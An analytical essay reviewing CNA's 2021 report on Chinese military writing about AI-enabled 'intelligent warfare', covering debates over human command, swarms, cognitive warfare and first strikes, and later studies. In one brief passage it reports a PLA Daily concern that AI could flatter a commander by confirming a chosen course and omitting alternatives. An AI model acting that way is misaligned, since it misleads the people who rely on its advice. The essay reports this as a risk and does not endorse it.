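# CNA's 2021 report "The PLA and Intelligent Warfare: A Preliminary Analysis"

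## What the report is and how it was made

*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) is a 46-page study of what Chinese writers expect from war fought with artificial intelligence (AI). The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Kevin Pollpeter and Amanda Kerrigan wrote the study, with contributions by Andrew Ilachinski. Its publisher, CNA, is an independent non-profit research organisation in the United States that runs the Center for Naval Analyses, the only federally funded research centre serving the US Department of the Navy. CNA's China specialists do much of their work out of public view, as Mattis noted in *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* (2015), but CNA cleared this study for public release on 1 October 2021.

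Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed 52 articles from the Chinese press. Their main conclusion is that Chinese writers were still debating what "intelligent warfare" is and what effects it would have. Most of the articles don't define the term, and the writers disagree about basic matters such as how much control people should keep over machines. Pollpeter and Kerrigan inferred from this disagreement that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of intelligent warfare, and that it probably wouldn't have a doctrine until it did. They still expected the PLA to adopt AI and autonomous weapons before the debate was settled, because the military benefits were plain, the leadership had asked for it and other militaries were moving toward them too. Two weeks earlier, Bassler and Noon (2021) had similarly reported in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* that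 the PLA had adopted neither a definition nor a formal plan.

### Three stages and a slogan

Chinese military writers describe intelligent warfare as the last of three stages. The first, mechanization, occupied much of the twentieth century. Machines replaced human strength, and military advantage depended on how far tanks, ships and aircraft could move and how much their ammunition could destroy. Informatization began in the 1990s. Networks joined separate weapons into a "system of systems", and the advantage went to the side that could collect information and deny it to the enemy. The third stage, intelligentization, adds AI and autonomous machines. It differs from the second because AI takes over functions that people used to perform, while information systems assist the people performing them.

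In practice the stages overlap. China's Ministry of National Defense announced in November 2020 that the PLA had "basically achieved mechanization" and made significant progress in informatization. By the ministry's account, the PLA was still working on the second stage, informatization, while its newspaper published articles about the third, intelligent warfare. Several Chinese authors treat intelligent warfare as a highly evolved form of informatized warfare, since it also depends on information moving through networks.

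The political starting point was a speech by Xi Jinping, China's leader, to the 19th Party Congress on 18 October 2017. The Party holds this congress every five years. In the military section of the speech, Xi called for the PLA to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization", in the translation that Pollpeter and Kerrigan quote. The clumsier official English, "speed up development of intelligent military", appears in the bilingual text from CSIS, a Washington think tank, and in China Daily's *Xi Jinping delivers report to CPC congress, stressing socialism* (2017).

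The call appears in a list, between strengthening "the application of military strength" and improving joint operations, and Xi did not define it. The same section sets dates for other goals: mechanization by 2020, a basically modern military by 2035 and "world-class forces" by the middle of the century. According to The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions*, Party documents often give little detail, and the bureaucracy usually has to turn their general guidance into plans. The newspaper writers of 2017 to 2020 were therefore supplying most of the phrase's meaning themselves. At the next congress, in 2022, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces", as quoted in the translator's note to Zhang (2024), *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*.

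Pollpeter and Kerrigan distinguish two terms. *Intelligent warfare* (zhinenghua zhanzheng, which others translate as "intelligentized warfare") tends to refer to the use of AI in war itself, such as in particular combat operations. *Military intelligentization* (junshi zhinenghua), Xi's phrase, is broader and covers any military purpose AI might serve. They concede that Chinese writers often use the two together and sometimes use the first as broadly as the second. One of the few definitions they found, from a November 2019 article by Xu Jinhua, Huang Heqing and Yuan Yi, describes AI spreading through "various fields of military construction" to enhance, extend and replace human intelligence. Pollpeter and Kerrigan present this as a definition of intelligent warfare, but it reads more like a definition of intelligentization, which is also the word in the article's title. The Pentagon's 2021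 report on China's military also mixes the two ideas, explaining "intelligentized" as China's "concept of future warfare" in the passage quoted in CFR's *DOD's 2021 China Military Power Report*.

The writers agreed that AI would enter every part of military work: command, weapons, training, logistics and intelligence. They also agreed that this would require data, algorithms and computing power. Data are often called the "new oil", and researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), the PLA's highest-level institute for research on military science, wanted centralised databases with common formats and open standards. Several writers called algorithms the core of AI. Some pictured war as a contest between algorithms, in which the side with the better ones predicts the battlefield faster and more accurately. A few hoped that quantum, photonic and biological computers would provide the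 computing power.

### Earlier work in English

English-language work had covered the subject before CNA's 2021 report. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), published within weeks of Xi's speech, described the PLA's expected shift from informatized to "intelligentized" warfare. Kania drew on sources including government plans, media reports, academic articles and technical publications.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite two later works as recent contributions. *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) examines drones, robotic vehicles, unmanned boats and missiles. As early as 2011, the PLA's official dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon fully matching that definition, and noted that the Central Military Commission, which commands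 the PLA, had published no AI strategy. *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (Dahm, 2020), which is closer to CNA's report, examines commentaries in the military press and argues that AI would serve an existing Chinese strategy of paralysing an enemy by attacking the information networks that hold its forces together.

The main contribution of Pollpeter and Kerrigan's study is its attempt to describe a whole body of writing, with a start date, an end date and some counts, whereas Dahm chose articles to illustrate an argument.

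### The sample and the counts

The sample runs from 18 October 2017, the day of Xi's speech, to 1 December 2020. Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched for "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare" and ended up with 52 articles from six outlets. They published the shares as percentages, which the last column below converts into approximate numbers of articles.

| Outlet | Publisher | Share | Articles |
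|---|---|---|---|
| PLA Daily | the military (its official newspaper) | 69% | 36 |
| Study Times | Central Party School | 9% | 5 |
| China Social Science News | Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | 8% | 4 |
| China National Defense News | Political Work Department of the Central Military Commission | 6% | 3 |
| Science and Technology Daily | Ministry of Science and Technology | 4% | 2 |
| China Youth Daily | Communist Youth League | 4% | 2 |

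Three quarters of the 52 articles come from the military's own press. AMS authors wrote over a quarter of the 52. This gives the sample some authority, because the academy is charged with bringing disruptive technologies into the PLA's warfighting theory and doctrine.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan then coded the articles by marking which themes each one discussed. They report that human-machine teaming appears in 34 of the 52 articles (65%) and that at least one of data, algorithms and computing power appears in 31. Ethical issues appear in 11 (21%), and about a fifth of the articles discuss the future battlefield.

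These numbers count the articles that discuss each topic. An article is among the 34 if it discusses people and machines working together, regardless of who its author thinks should be in charge. Pollpeter and Kerrigan give no figures for how many writers hold each position, and instead write "most", "many", "some" or "a minority". Readers can sometimes estimate the order of magnitude from the footnotes. For example, the passage on AI and first strikes cites four articles in all.

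### How far the method carries

Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that the ideas in these outlets may not represent official policy. They also warn that newspapers are not research publications, so their writers' views may not match what the technology can do, and readers may learn little from the study about the systems the PLA is developing or deploying.

Both warnings are fair, but the first needs some refinement. Mattis ranks Chinese military texts by how much of the institution stands behind them. *The Science of Military Strategy* (2013), which 35 AMS researchers wrote in coordination with other PLA departments, outranks a book like *Unrestricted Warfare*, in which two colonels gave their own opinions. A signed column in PLA Daily ranks low by this standard. Dahm calls such columns "far from authoritative guidance" but adds that publication in official media carries the military establishment's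 tacit endorsement. There is also a precedent for taking them seriously. After a Chinese defence white paper announced in 2002 that war was developing towards informatization, military writers argued for years over what this meant, and their debate formed the basis of later doctrine. The 2019 white paper used similar language about intelligent warfare, which it placed "on the horizon". Pollpeter and Kerrigan do not cite the 2019 paper, which is odd because both Kania and Dahm had used it. But the precedent supports their decision to study such arguments before doctrine exists.

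The study is harder to defend on transparency. Pollpeter and Kerrigan did not publish a codebook defining their themes or a list of the 52 articles in their sample. They also do not name the database they searched or explain how they judged relevance. Of the 54 entries in the bibliography, only 39 are Chinese press articles from the period studied. The others include American reports, official documents and other background works. Outsiders therefore cannot identify 13 of the articles, a quarter of the sample.

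In January 2020 three authors published "Intelligent Warfare, What Stays the Same", which Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite several times. A companion piece covered what changes, and Dahm took from it four future types of operation, including attrition by autonomous swarms and surprise attack by machines that lie dormant until someone activates them. The companion's title contains one of CNA's two search terms, but the piece is not in the bibliography. Readers have no way to find out whether it is among the 13 unnamed articles or the search missed it.

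Of the 39 identifiable articles, two date from 2017, seven from 2018, 23 from 2019 and seven from 2020, so the "ongoing debate" is largely the debate of a single year. The articles are not all independent of one another, since Chen Dongheng wrote or co-wrote four of them. Three of the 39 belong to a weekly AMS series in PLA Daily on military big data, which ran from September to November 2019 and will have raised the count for data, algorithms and computing power. The Asan Forum article warns that it can be hard to tell well-informed Chinese experts from merely prolific ones, and counting articles does not distinguish between them.

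The report also has mistakes in its citations, most seriously in the passages on cognitive warfare, meaning operations to shape what an enemy perceives, believes and decides. Pollpeter and Kerrigan write that falsifying, blocking or manipulating data can slow an adversary's reactions and cause errors of judgement, and that such operations will become more common in intelligent warfare. Their only sources for this are two articles on conflict in cyberspace from the journal *China Military Science*, one from 2014 and one from early 2017. Both predate Xi's speech, and the journal is not among the six outlets. They also write that cognitive warfare offers a way of "winning without fighting" by sapping enemy morale. Their source is a PLA Daily article of 17 October 2017, which was published one day before the review period begins and is missing from the bibliography.

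Some articles in the sample still support the broader finding. They call cognitive warfare an important part of intelligent warfare, and one from December 2019 describes fabricated images and tampering with enemy command systems. Other articles in the sample use the phrase "winning without fighting", but in connection with better algorithms. The older sources cannot show that the particular argument about corrupted data was part of the discussion that followed Xi's call.

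Footnotes 32 and 48 cite a 1998 essay by the historian Wang Gungwu about Chinese people living overseas. This is evidently a mistake, perhaps a confusion with one of the several authors in the sample who share the surname Wang. The mistake is harmless in note 32, which also cites two relevant articles for the point that people and machines have complementary strengths. Note 48 cites no other source. It accompanies the description of an article whose author appears to demand strict human control over autonomous weapons at every step from observing a target to acting against it. This is the strictest position in the study's survey of views on command, and readers cannot trace it to a Chinese author.

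The remaining errors are small. The bibliography dates Luo Fengqi's article on the weaknesses of military AI to 27 December 2020, after the window closes, but the article's web address gives 27 February. The notes spell another author's name as both "Chong" and "Dong" Zhiqiang. The executive summary adds the polar regions to the places where AI will extend war, but the chapter on the battlefield gives no source for this claim.

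None of this undermines the main conclusion. To show that Chinese writers disagreed, Pollpeter and Kerrigan needed only articles that contradict one another, and they cite many by author and title. The account of the three stages is equally easy to check. Claims about how common a view was are weaker because they depend on coding that nobody else can repeat. Claims that something was absent are the weakest, such as the finding that no article proposed AI as a remedy for poor professional skills among PLA officers. Confirming that finding would require all 52 articles, and it would still hold only for a few newspapers over three years. Other researchers have since read more widely, including Wang, Lathrop and colleagues in their 2026 study for the research organisation RAND, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*.

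## Who decides: humans and machines in command

Chinese writers often use the OODA loop to explain how AI would help a commander. In this model of combat decision-making, devised by US Air Force colonel John Boyd, a combatant observes the situation, orients by working out what it means, decides what to do, and acts. The action changes the situation, so the loop starts again. A side that completes the loop faster can act while its opponent is still responding to a situation that no longer exists.

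### How AI would speed up a decision

This loop depends on data, algorithms and computing power. Sensors supply the data for observation. Algorithms sort the data, predict what the enemy will do and propose responses, which covers orientation and part of the decision. Computing power determines whether the algorithms finish in time. For example, if a radar picks up an unknown aircraft, an algorithm trained on earlier flights could classify it, predict its course and rank the possible responses while a human staff was still comparing reports. But the algorithm may misclassify the aircraft if its training data is poor, or finish too late to be useful if it lacks computing power.

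The writers Dahm read see the decision as the bottleneck in the loop. Pollpeter and Kerrigan collected some claims that AI would cut the process to milliseconds. People need about a quarter of a second just to react to something they see, so they cannot take part in a decision made that fast. A writer who promises millisecond decisions must therefore either let the machine decide or assume that people made the real decision earlier, when they set the machine's rules. Dahm found the second idea in Chinese military theory, which holds that commanders can build control into the design of systems and into plans made before a conflict.

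Such promises were still appearing in 2024, when Major General Zeng Haiqing wrote that intelligent combat systems could "see, understand, learn, and think" and so shorten the loop. Wang and colleagues, who quote Zeng, reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 and found many reports of PLA units using AI to manage supplies, but only conceptual discussion of a faster loop, with no concrete applications or published results. They also doubt that AI can speed up every step equally. They judged that the AI of late 2025 was well suited to identifying and classifying targets but lacked the grasp of causes and risks needed for decisions in ambiguous situations.

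Data were also still scarce. In 2019, AMS researchers had asked for common formats and central databases. The researchers in Wang and colleagues' review had little real-world data on underwater environments or complex air combat, and were still proposing standard measurements, more data collection, artificial data and algorithms that can learn from small samples. Two professors at the PLA's Army Engineering University also worried that an enemy could attack the computing centres or the power plants that supply them.

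### Why most writers keep people in command

Most of the writers surveyed in CNA's report expect people to stay in command. They argue that machines depend on people to design them, that war is a contest between people, that machines lack creativity, and that people are better at finding a machine's weaknesses.

These arguments differ in how much they prove. People design sea mines, but nobody chooses the target when one explodes. Likewise, political leaders could choose a war's aims and leave every shot to software, and the war would still be a contest between people. The claims about creativity and weaknesses bear more directly on command because they concern the quality of decisions, but they could stop being true as machines improve.

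The arguments draw on an older doctrine that people are the "decisive factor" in war. In Marxist theory, people make history through their labour, and tools are products of that labour. Mao Zedong applied the idea to war in *On Protracted War* in 1938, when China was fighting a better-armed Japan. He wrote that weapons are important but that people decide the outcome. This was encouraging for an army short of weapons, and it became orthodoxy. An officer who wrote in the military's newspaper that machines will decide wars would be contradicting Mao, so each repetition of the phrase may not be an independent judgement about AI.

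According to Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, PLA Daily writers also argue that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war. This argument would apply even if a machine made better decisions than any general.

Takagi (2025) reviewed more than 370 PLA Daily articles in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* and likewise found writers who see current AI as an aid to planning that cannot completely replace people. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports that a PLA Daily article from New Year's Eve 2024 gave AI's lack of self-awareness as another reason it cannot replace people.

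### The case for machines taking over

A minority of the writers in CNA's sample expect people to lose their role in command. They argue that combat will become too fast and complex for human minds, so a commander who insists on approving each step will lose to an enemy who does not. One of them cites AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and argues that a machine able to beat a master at a game of strategy may also come to outdo a commander.

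The match is evidence against the claim that machines lack creativity. In the second game AlphaGo played a move that professionals first took for a mistake and later admired. But Lee won the fourth game with a move to which the program had assigned a very low probability, which fits the majority's claim that people can find a machine's weaknesses. Go is also a poor model of war. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practise by playing millions of games against itself. Commanders have none of these advantages, and combat data is scarce as a result.

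The two camps are less separate than Pollpeter and Kerrigan's account suggests. Their footnotes cite the same articles, by Li Minghai, Chai Shan and He Lei, for both the majority and minority views. The articles may have described both positions, or the writers may have held parts of each, so readers cannot count the supporters of each view from the footnotes.

### How much control

The writers who want people in command also disagree about what command involves. Their views range from having commanders decide at every level to having people set the goals, supply the software and data, and leave the rest to machines.

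Other studies of the Chinese debate describe positions between these two. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, found an expectation that "human-machine collaborative decision making" would become the norm, with AI and officers compensating for each other's weaknesses. Lim describes a familiar progression in PLA Daily from "human-in-the-loop" to "human-on-the-loop" and "human-out-of-the-loop", in which commanders delegate limited autonomy but keep the authority to intervene. The table orders the positions from most to least human control.

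| Position | What people do | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Human decision throughout | Commanders decide at every level | Pollpeter and Kerrigan |
| Shared decision | Officers and AI make decisions together | Iida |
| Supervised autonomy | Commanders delegate limited tasks and can step in | Lim |
| Goals only | People set goals and provide software and data | Pollpeter and Kerrigan |

The strictest version of the top position, human control at every step of an attack, relies on a mistaken footnote. The bottom position, no human involvement between the order to begin an operation and its end, is easier to trace. It comes from an article by Fu, Yang and Xu, whom Pollpeter and Kerrigan also cite for Mao's doctrine that people are the decisive factor in war. The two ideas are compatible if people decide the outcome by choosing the goals and building the machines, so a writer's support for the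 doctrine is a poor guide to what they would allow a weapon to do.

### AI and the "five incapables"

All of these positions except the last depend on commanders who can judge a situation well. The PLA's leaders have doubted for years that enough of their officers can do this. The "five incapables", a slogan from 2015, refers to "some" officers who cannot judge situations, understand the intentions of higher authorities, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Blasko (2019), in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts*, reports that the slogan had appeared in 163 PLA Daily articles by the end of 2018. Blasko, a retired US Army attaché in Beijing, argues that such criticism is not meant to mislead foreigners. Units study it in compulsory political sessions, and commanders use it to justify training. In 2016 the PLA designed 17 large exercises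 to address the five incapables.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article in their sample that proposed AI as a remedy, even though software that interprets a battlefield and proposes orders would help with most of the problems on the list. PLA Daily was publishing articles about both AI and these problems in the same years, so its writers could have connected them.

Wang and colleagues' larger review lists the use of AI to make up for officers' shortcomings as a question for future research and a development "worth watching closely". It did find concern that AI would demand more of officers. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued that users must ask the right questions, understand the limits of AI and settle who is accountable. Other researchers proposed standard courses and a library of teaching cases. An officer who cannot judge a situation may also be unable to tell when a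 machine's assessment of it is wrong. According to a PLA Daily article covered by the South China Morning Post, AI that flatters its user could confirm a choice the commander has already made and leave out the alternatives.

Some analysts read the Chinese material differently. FPRI (2025), a US foreign-policy institute, argues that China has turned to AI as a substitute for combat experience, through realistic wargames, predictive models and planning software. According to the Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut around missing experience and immature doctrine. Neither claim contradicts CNA's finding outright. Officers who practise in wargames still make the decisions afterwards. Pollpeter and Kerrigan looked for a proposal that goes further, using AI because an officer's judgement is poor, and did not find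 one.

### The weak-officer argument in 2026

American analysts have since predicted that the PLA might adopt this proposal. In *China's AI Arsenal*, a *Foreign Affairs* article that draws on thousands of PLA procurement requests, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) write that China's leaders do not trust the military's chain of command and fear that a fast-moving conflict would overwhelm it. They conclude that the PLA "may be tempted" to use decision-support systems as alternatives to a "weak, inexperienced officer corps", but warn that relying too heavily on these systems could lead it to misread military and diplomatic signals.

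The requests are good evidence that the PLA wants these systems, but weaker evidence of its motives. A military might order the same software to help capable officers or to work around incapable ones. Bresnick and colleagues note that the United States, whose personnel they describe as well trained and experienced, is also developing AI for planning and targeting. Their argument about motive depends mainly on what is already known about the PLA's officers, and they are right to present it as a possibility.

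Lim tested the idea against what the PLA publishes. He collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026, selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control, and searched the full texts for combinations of words. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it placed the final decision or the responsibility with a person, in phrases such as "the commander decides".

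| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Articles affirming the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3-fold |

Affirmations of human authority grew by about 19% a year, against about 15% for AI coverage as a whole. These figures support Lim's conclusion that growing enthusiasm for AI has not crowded out the message, but they do not show that the newspaper became much more committed to human command. Many articles about AI have no reason to discuss who commands. Articles that link AI to command are a better comparison, and Lim reports that these roughly tripled. The share of them affirming human authority rose by only about an eighth, and it may hardly have changed, since the tripling is approximate.

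The method has other limits. Lim did not classify the articles by hand, and "human-in-the-loop" is one of the phrases that could qualify an article. A writer who used it while predicting that people would eventually leave the loop might be counted as a defender of human command. Nothing appears in PLA Daily without official approval, so Lim treats the counts as evidence of the institution's public commitments and makes no claim about officers' private beliefs. The counts also do not show what units do with their software. Editors might even be repeating the point often because they see a growing temptation to let machines decide.

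Within those limits, Lim found almost no support in the newspaper for replacing commanders' judgement with AI. This agrees with CNA's finding and draws on far more articles. It doesn't refute Bresnick and colleagues, who were writing about what leaders might do. Lim thinks Xi may be trying to make this change despite the military's stated position. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Zhang had warned in 2009 that the PLA was falling behind foreign militaries because it had not fought for so long. By August 2026 only two of the Central Military Commission's seven members remained, Xi and a career discipline inspector. The purge shows that Xi distrusts senior officers, but it is not direct evidence that he intends to replace them with AI.

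If he does, the data may prove unreliable. Software that advises commanders often relies on reports that people write, such as assessments of a unit's readiness to fight. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate, and the software would learn from their exaggerations. Systems that use radar or camera data are less exposed to this problem. Lim found about 340 articles linking AI to data quality or management, but none connected the pressure to misreport with the data military AI would depend on. He acknowledges that the writers may see the problem but be unable to say so, because the pressure comes from Xi's own campaign.

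### Whether the minority view has grown

In January 2025 PLA Daily gave a full page to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), which took the minority's premise further than AlphaGo. The essay considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence. Rong and Hu both teach at the National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu Xiaofeng held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

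Rong and Hu ask whether people could control a machine more capable than themselves, and cite the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who has said he knows of no case in which a lesser intelligence controlled a greater one. They also argue that AGI loses much of its power to deter an enemy if people keep the authority to fire, but that handing over this authority leaves decisions about life and death to machines with no stake in either. They finally side with the majority and argue that AI must stay under human control, because people could misuse it on impulse and because its training leaves it biased.

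Rong and Hu's essay put the minority's question on a prominent page under a senior author's name, but it did not adopt the minority's answer. The earlier writers expected speed to force people out, while Rong and Hu treat the loss of human control as a danger to prevent. The essay's English translator found no visible follow-up in PLA writing, which turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

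Descriptions of particular systems leave more decisions to machines. Two days after the essay, PLA Daily published an article, quoted by Wang and colleagues, by Gao Kai and Chen Liang of an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command. Gao and Chen proposed assigning strikes roughly the way a ride-hailing service assigns drivers. A system would issue a live list of targets, compare the available weapons, assign the strikes and complete the attack "autonomously", without commanders choosing the weapon in advance. Pressure for speed has continued since then. Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* reports that in April 2026 a PLA Daily commentary on the US-Israeli campaign against Iran called for faster adoption of AI.

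## Unmanned systems, cognitive operations and the risk of war

The April 2026 commentary was about AI that armed forces had already used. Liu reports that PLA Daily called the campaign against Iran a "turning point" and the first to use AI throughout the cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence and identifying targets to planning and assessing results. The newspaper urged the PLA to focus on battlefield awareness, for instance through early-warning systems that track targets and predict an enemy's intentions. The commentary drew on American and Israeli operations, so it is not evidence of what Chinese systems can do. The writers of 2017 to 2020 had no such war to study, and most of what they wrote about combat was forecast, some of it close to science fiction.

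### Swarms and small units

The writers in CNA's sample agree that AI will reduce the need for people on the battlefield, one of the few points on which Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no dissent. Lu Zhisheng wrote in PLA Daily in October 2018 that unmanned systems would detect targets and launch attacks on their own, depending on a target's location, size and state.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan list four kinds of unmanned operation. In a "lone wolf" operation, about which they say little more, a single machine works independently. In a "Trojan horse" operation, machines move secretly into position before a surprise attack. A swarm is a large number of cheap machines that coordinate with one another. In a "mothership swarm", a larger craft carries and commands the small ones, and crewed and uncrewed vehicles attack together to overwhelm a defence. The footnotes cite one article for each kind, Li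 Minghai's for the lone wolf, Dong Jianmin's for the mothership and Lu's for the other two, so the list combines the work of three writers. The piece that Dahm used has similar ideas about swarms and dormant machines.

Swarms received the most attention. Tao Liang argued in Study Times in August 2018 that thousands of cheap machines could exhaust an expensive defence and achieve "maximum combat effectiveness at a minimal cost". An air-defence battery with 60 interceptors cannot stop a 61st drone, even if every shot hits. It can stop 50, but the defender may spend far more on missiles than the attacker spent on drones. A swarm could also scout at close range, jam and deceive, and would survive losing some of its drones.

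This works only while stopping a drone costs the defender more than the drone costs the attacker. Jamming, guns or an enemy's own swarms could change that. Tao foresaw "wars of attrition of swarms", in which the advantage would presumably go to whoever could build replacements faster.

In April 2019 Li Minghai made the opposite case, arguing that if AI makes each unit more effective, a military needs fewer units to achieve what it did in earlier wars. Li's units would be small and would operate worldwide, on land, at sea and in the air together. Some would consist only of machines, and others of people and machines.

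Pollpeter and Kerrigan say that the two views conflict, but Tao was counting machines and Li was counting units, and a small unit could control a large swarm. The opening of their chapter on the battlefield contains a clearer contradiction. It says that taking people out of weapons will reduce the number of platforms (ships, aircraft and vehicles) that a mission needs, but swarms of thousands suggest the opposite. They attribute this claim about platforms to Chinese writers in general, yet the only article they cite for anything like it is Li's.

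"The PLA and Intelligent Warfare" also infers that unmanned war could deprive the PLA of some of its traditional strengths. The PLA has long counted political indoctrination and its soldiers' willingness to sacrifice themselves as advantages over richer enemies, but neither matters much when machines do the fighting. At least one writer, Ma Rongsheng, still expected "indestructible political beliefs" to help weaker forces beat stronger ones.

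Unmanned systems can also operate where crews cannot easily go. Chong Zhiqiang imagined autonomous systems hiding in the deep sea or deep space, close to important targets or chokepoints. The executive summary adds the polar regions. Li thought that three American craft, the X-37B space plane and the X-51A and HTV-2 hypersonic vehicles, could help the United States seize the initiative across several domains. The X-51A and HTV-2 were experimental vehicles that last flew in 2013 and 2011, years before Li wrote.

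### What counts as cognitive warfare

Some writers extended the battlefield further, to the internet and to "spiritual will". Tao said the aim of cognitive warfare was to "conquer the mind". Some writers ranked it as the most important part of intelligent warfare. They reasoned that people start and end wars for political purposes, so an army that changes what the enemy's people think can win without destroying enemy forces.

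Chong's list of methods shows how broad the term is. The first is to fabricate or alter sounds and images, or to use virtual reality, so that people believe something false, which is propaganda with better tools. The second is to tamper with the programs in an enemy's command system, so that even commanders who reason well would be working from corrupted information. The third is to take direct control of enemy machines through cyber or electromagnetic attack, which need not affect anyone's beliefs.

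Dong's example of an early cognitive attack belongs to the third kind. Russian troops in Syria used electronic warfare to take control of 6 of the 13 drones attacking an air base. Dong called this the prototype of "attacking the mind and controlling the brain". Pollpeter and Kerrigan date the attack to December 2017. Russia's defence ministry said it happened on the night of 5 to 6 January 2018, and that the 13 drones were heading for two sites, the Khmeimim air base and a naval facility at Tartus. By the ministry's account, air-defence missiles shot down the other seven. The Russians had interfered with aircraft that had no crew, and most militaries would call this electronic warfare.

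The term is so broad that it weakens one of CNA's forecasts. Pollpeter and Kerrigan expected the PLA to put more effort into propaganda and disinformation, and into attacks on the data, programs and computers behind an enemy's AI. Almost any Chinese hacking, jamming or online propaganda would fit, so later events could hardly prove the forecast wrong.

Other claims about the mind are not credible. Dong and Wang Ronghui both wrote of using electroencephalograms (EEGs) to "inject" thoughts into a person's brain, but an EEG only records the brain's electrical activity. Lu Shaode, citing unnamed media reports, wrote that the US military had used a brain-control weapon in 2007 to make a large number of Iraqi insurgents surrender, and that Russia had developed a "zombie gun". Pollpeter and Kerrigan repeat these claims without comment. Readers cannot simply dismiss these few newspaper writers as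 eccentrics, because they also supplied plausible ideas. Dong is the source for the mothership swarm, and Wang is one of the sources on surprise attack.

CNA's most specific forecast in this area has not come true. Pollpeter and Kerrigan thought that more emphasis on cognitive warfare would give a greater role to the Strategic Support Force, the PLA branch responsible for space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare. Xi dissolved it in April 2024, and three separate forces now cover space, cyberspace and information networks. Its work continues, so the change is weak evidence that the PLA values cognitive warfare less.

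### From four articles to a first strike

CNA's most serious warning is that the PLA may use autonomous weapons to strike first. Pollpeter and Kerrigan begin from four articles.

| Article | What CNA takes from it |
|---|---|
| Zhao and Zhang, July 2018 | AI allows rapid strikes, which could make first strikes easier |
| Li Minghai, January 2019 | Machines that can switch roles make operations more "daring and risky" and less predictable |
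| Wang Ronghui, April 2019 | Hidden machines can wait over a wide area and attack by surprise |
| Chong Zhiqiang, December 2019 | AI strengthens the ability to strike first, the "eternal winning mechanism" in war |

Citing the Pentagon's 2020 report on China, "The PLA and Intelligent Warfare" describes China's military strategy of "active defense" as having a strong offensive component that includes first strikes and possibly pre-emption, meaning an attack on an enemy who seems about to attack. From the articles and this strategy, it concludes that the PLA "may seek to strike first using autonomous systems". It found no discussion of escalation, meaning how an enemy might widen or intensify the war in response to a first strike, and says this matches earlier CNA work.

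CNA's argument is weakest where it infers the PLA's intentions from the articles, because a writer can predict that AI will make first strikes easier for every military without recommending that China launch one. Only Chong clearly recommends striking first. Li and Wang describe flexibility and ambush, which are useful in a war that has already begun. Zhao and Zhang's article is an ethical review, and CNA also cites it for the view that states will try to curb intelligent war because it would be so destructive. They may have mentioned first strikes as a danger.

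The strategy of active defence is stronger evidence, but it has nothing to do with AI. If it already allowed the PLA to strike first, four newspaper articles add only that AI might make a first strike quicker or harder to detect. The report's executive summary also limits the first-mover advantage to "during an armed conflict", while its conclusions omit this limit and mention pre-emption. The difference matters because firing first in a battle is an ordinary tactic, but political leaders decide whether to start a war, and a columnist's view of drones is weak evidence of what they would decide.

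The missing discussion of escalation deserves more weight, since an officer who plans a surprise attack without considering how the enemy might respond is dangerous whatever the weapon. But short newspaper columns about technology are a poor place to look for such discussion. Pollpeter and Kerrigan acknowledge that other PLA writings emphasise strategic and political stability, which is hard to reconcile with the talk of daring and risk. Their evidence supports the modest conclusion that some Chinese military writers saw the attractions of striking first with AI and did not discuss the consequences in the same articles.

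### Whether AI makes war likelier

Some of the writers thought that AI would make war more likely in general. They argued that if a government can send cheap robots in place of soldiers, it risks fewer lives and less money, so it has less reason to avoid war. They also argued that cheap and effective weapons could let weaker countries "even the odds" against powerful ones and could help terrorists.

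The second argument could also support the opposite conclusion, because a weak country that can defend itself is less tempting to attack, which may prevent a war. Pollpeter and Kerrigan read the passages about weaker militaries mainly as a hope of defeating the United States, but add that the writers may have recognised that such weapons could help others resist China.

A few writers expected states to limit intelligent war because it would do so much harm to a society in which AI and the internet connect almost everything. They compared the destructive power of AI weapons to that of nuclear weapons. These writers seem to have in mind a war that spreads through the networks civilians depend on, while the other side seems to picture robots fighting far from home. A government that started a war expecting only robots to fight would have underestimated the harm if the war spread to civilian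 networks.

### Three weaknesses

The writers who praised AI's speed also described ways in which it could fail. Pollpeter and Kerrigan group these into three.

The first is that military AI depends on electricity, networks and command centres, and an enemy can attack any of them with bombs, electromagnetic pulses or malicious software. This dependence could also raise the risk of war. If each side's forces rely on a few vulnerable centres, each side gains from hitting the other's first and fears waiting too long.

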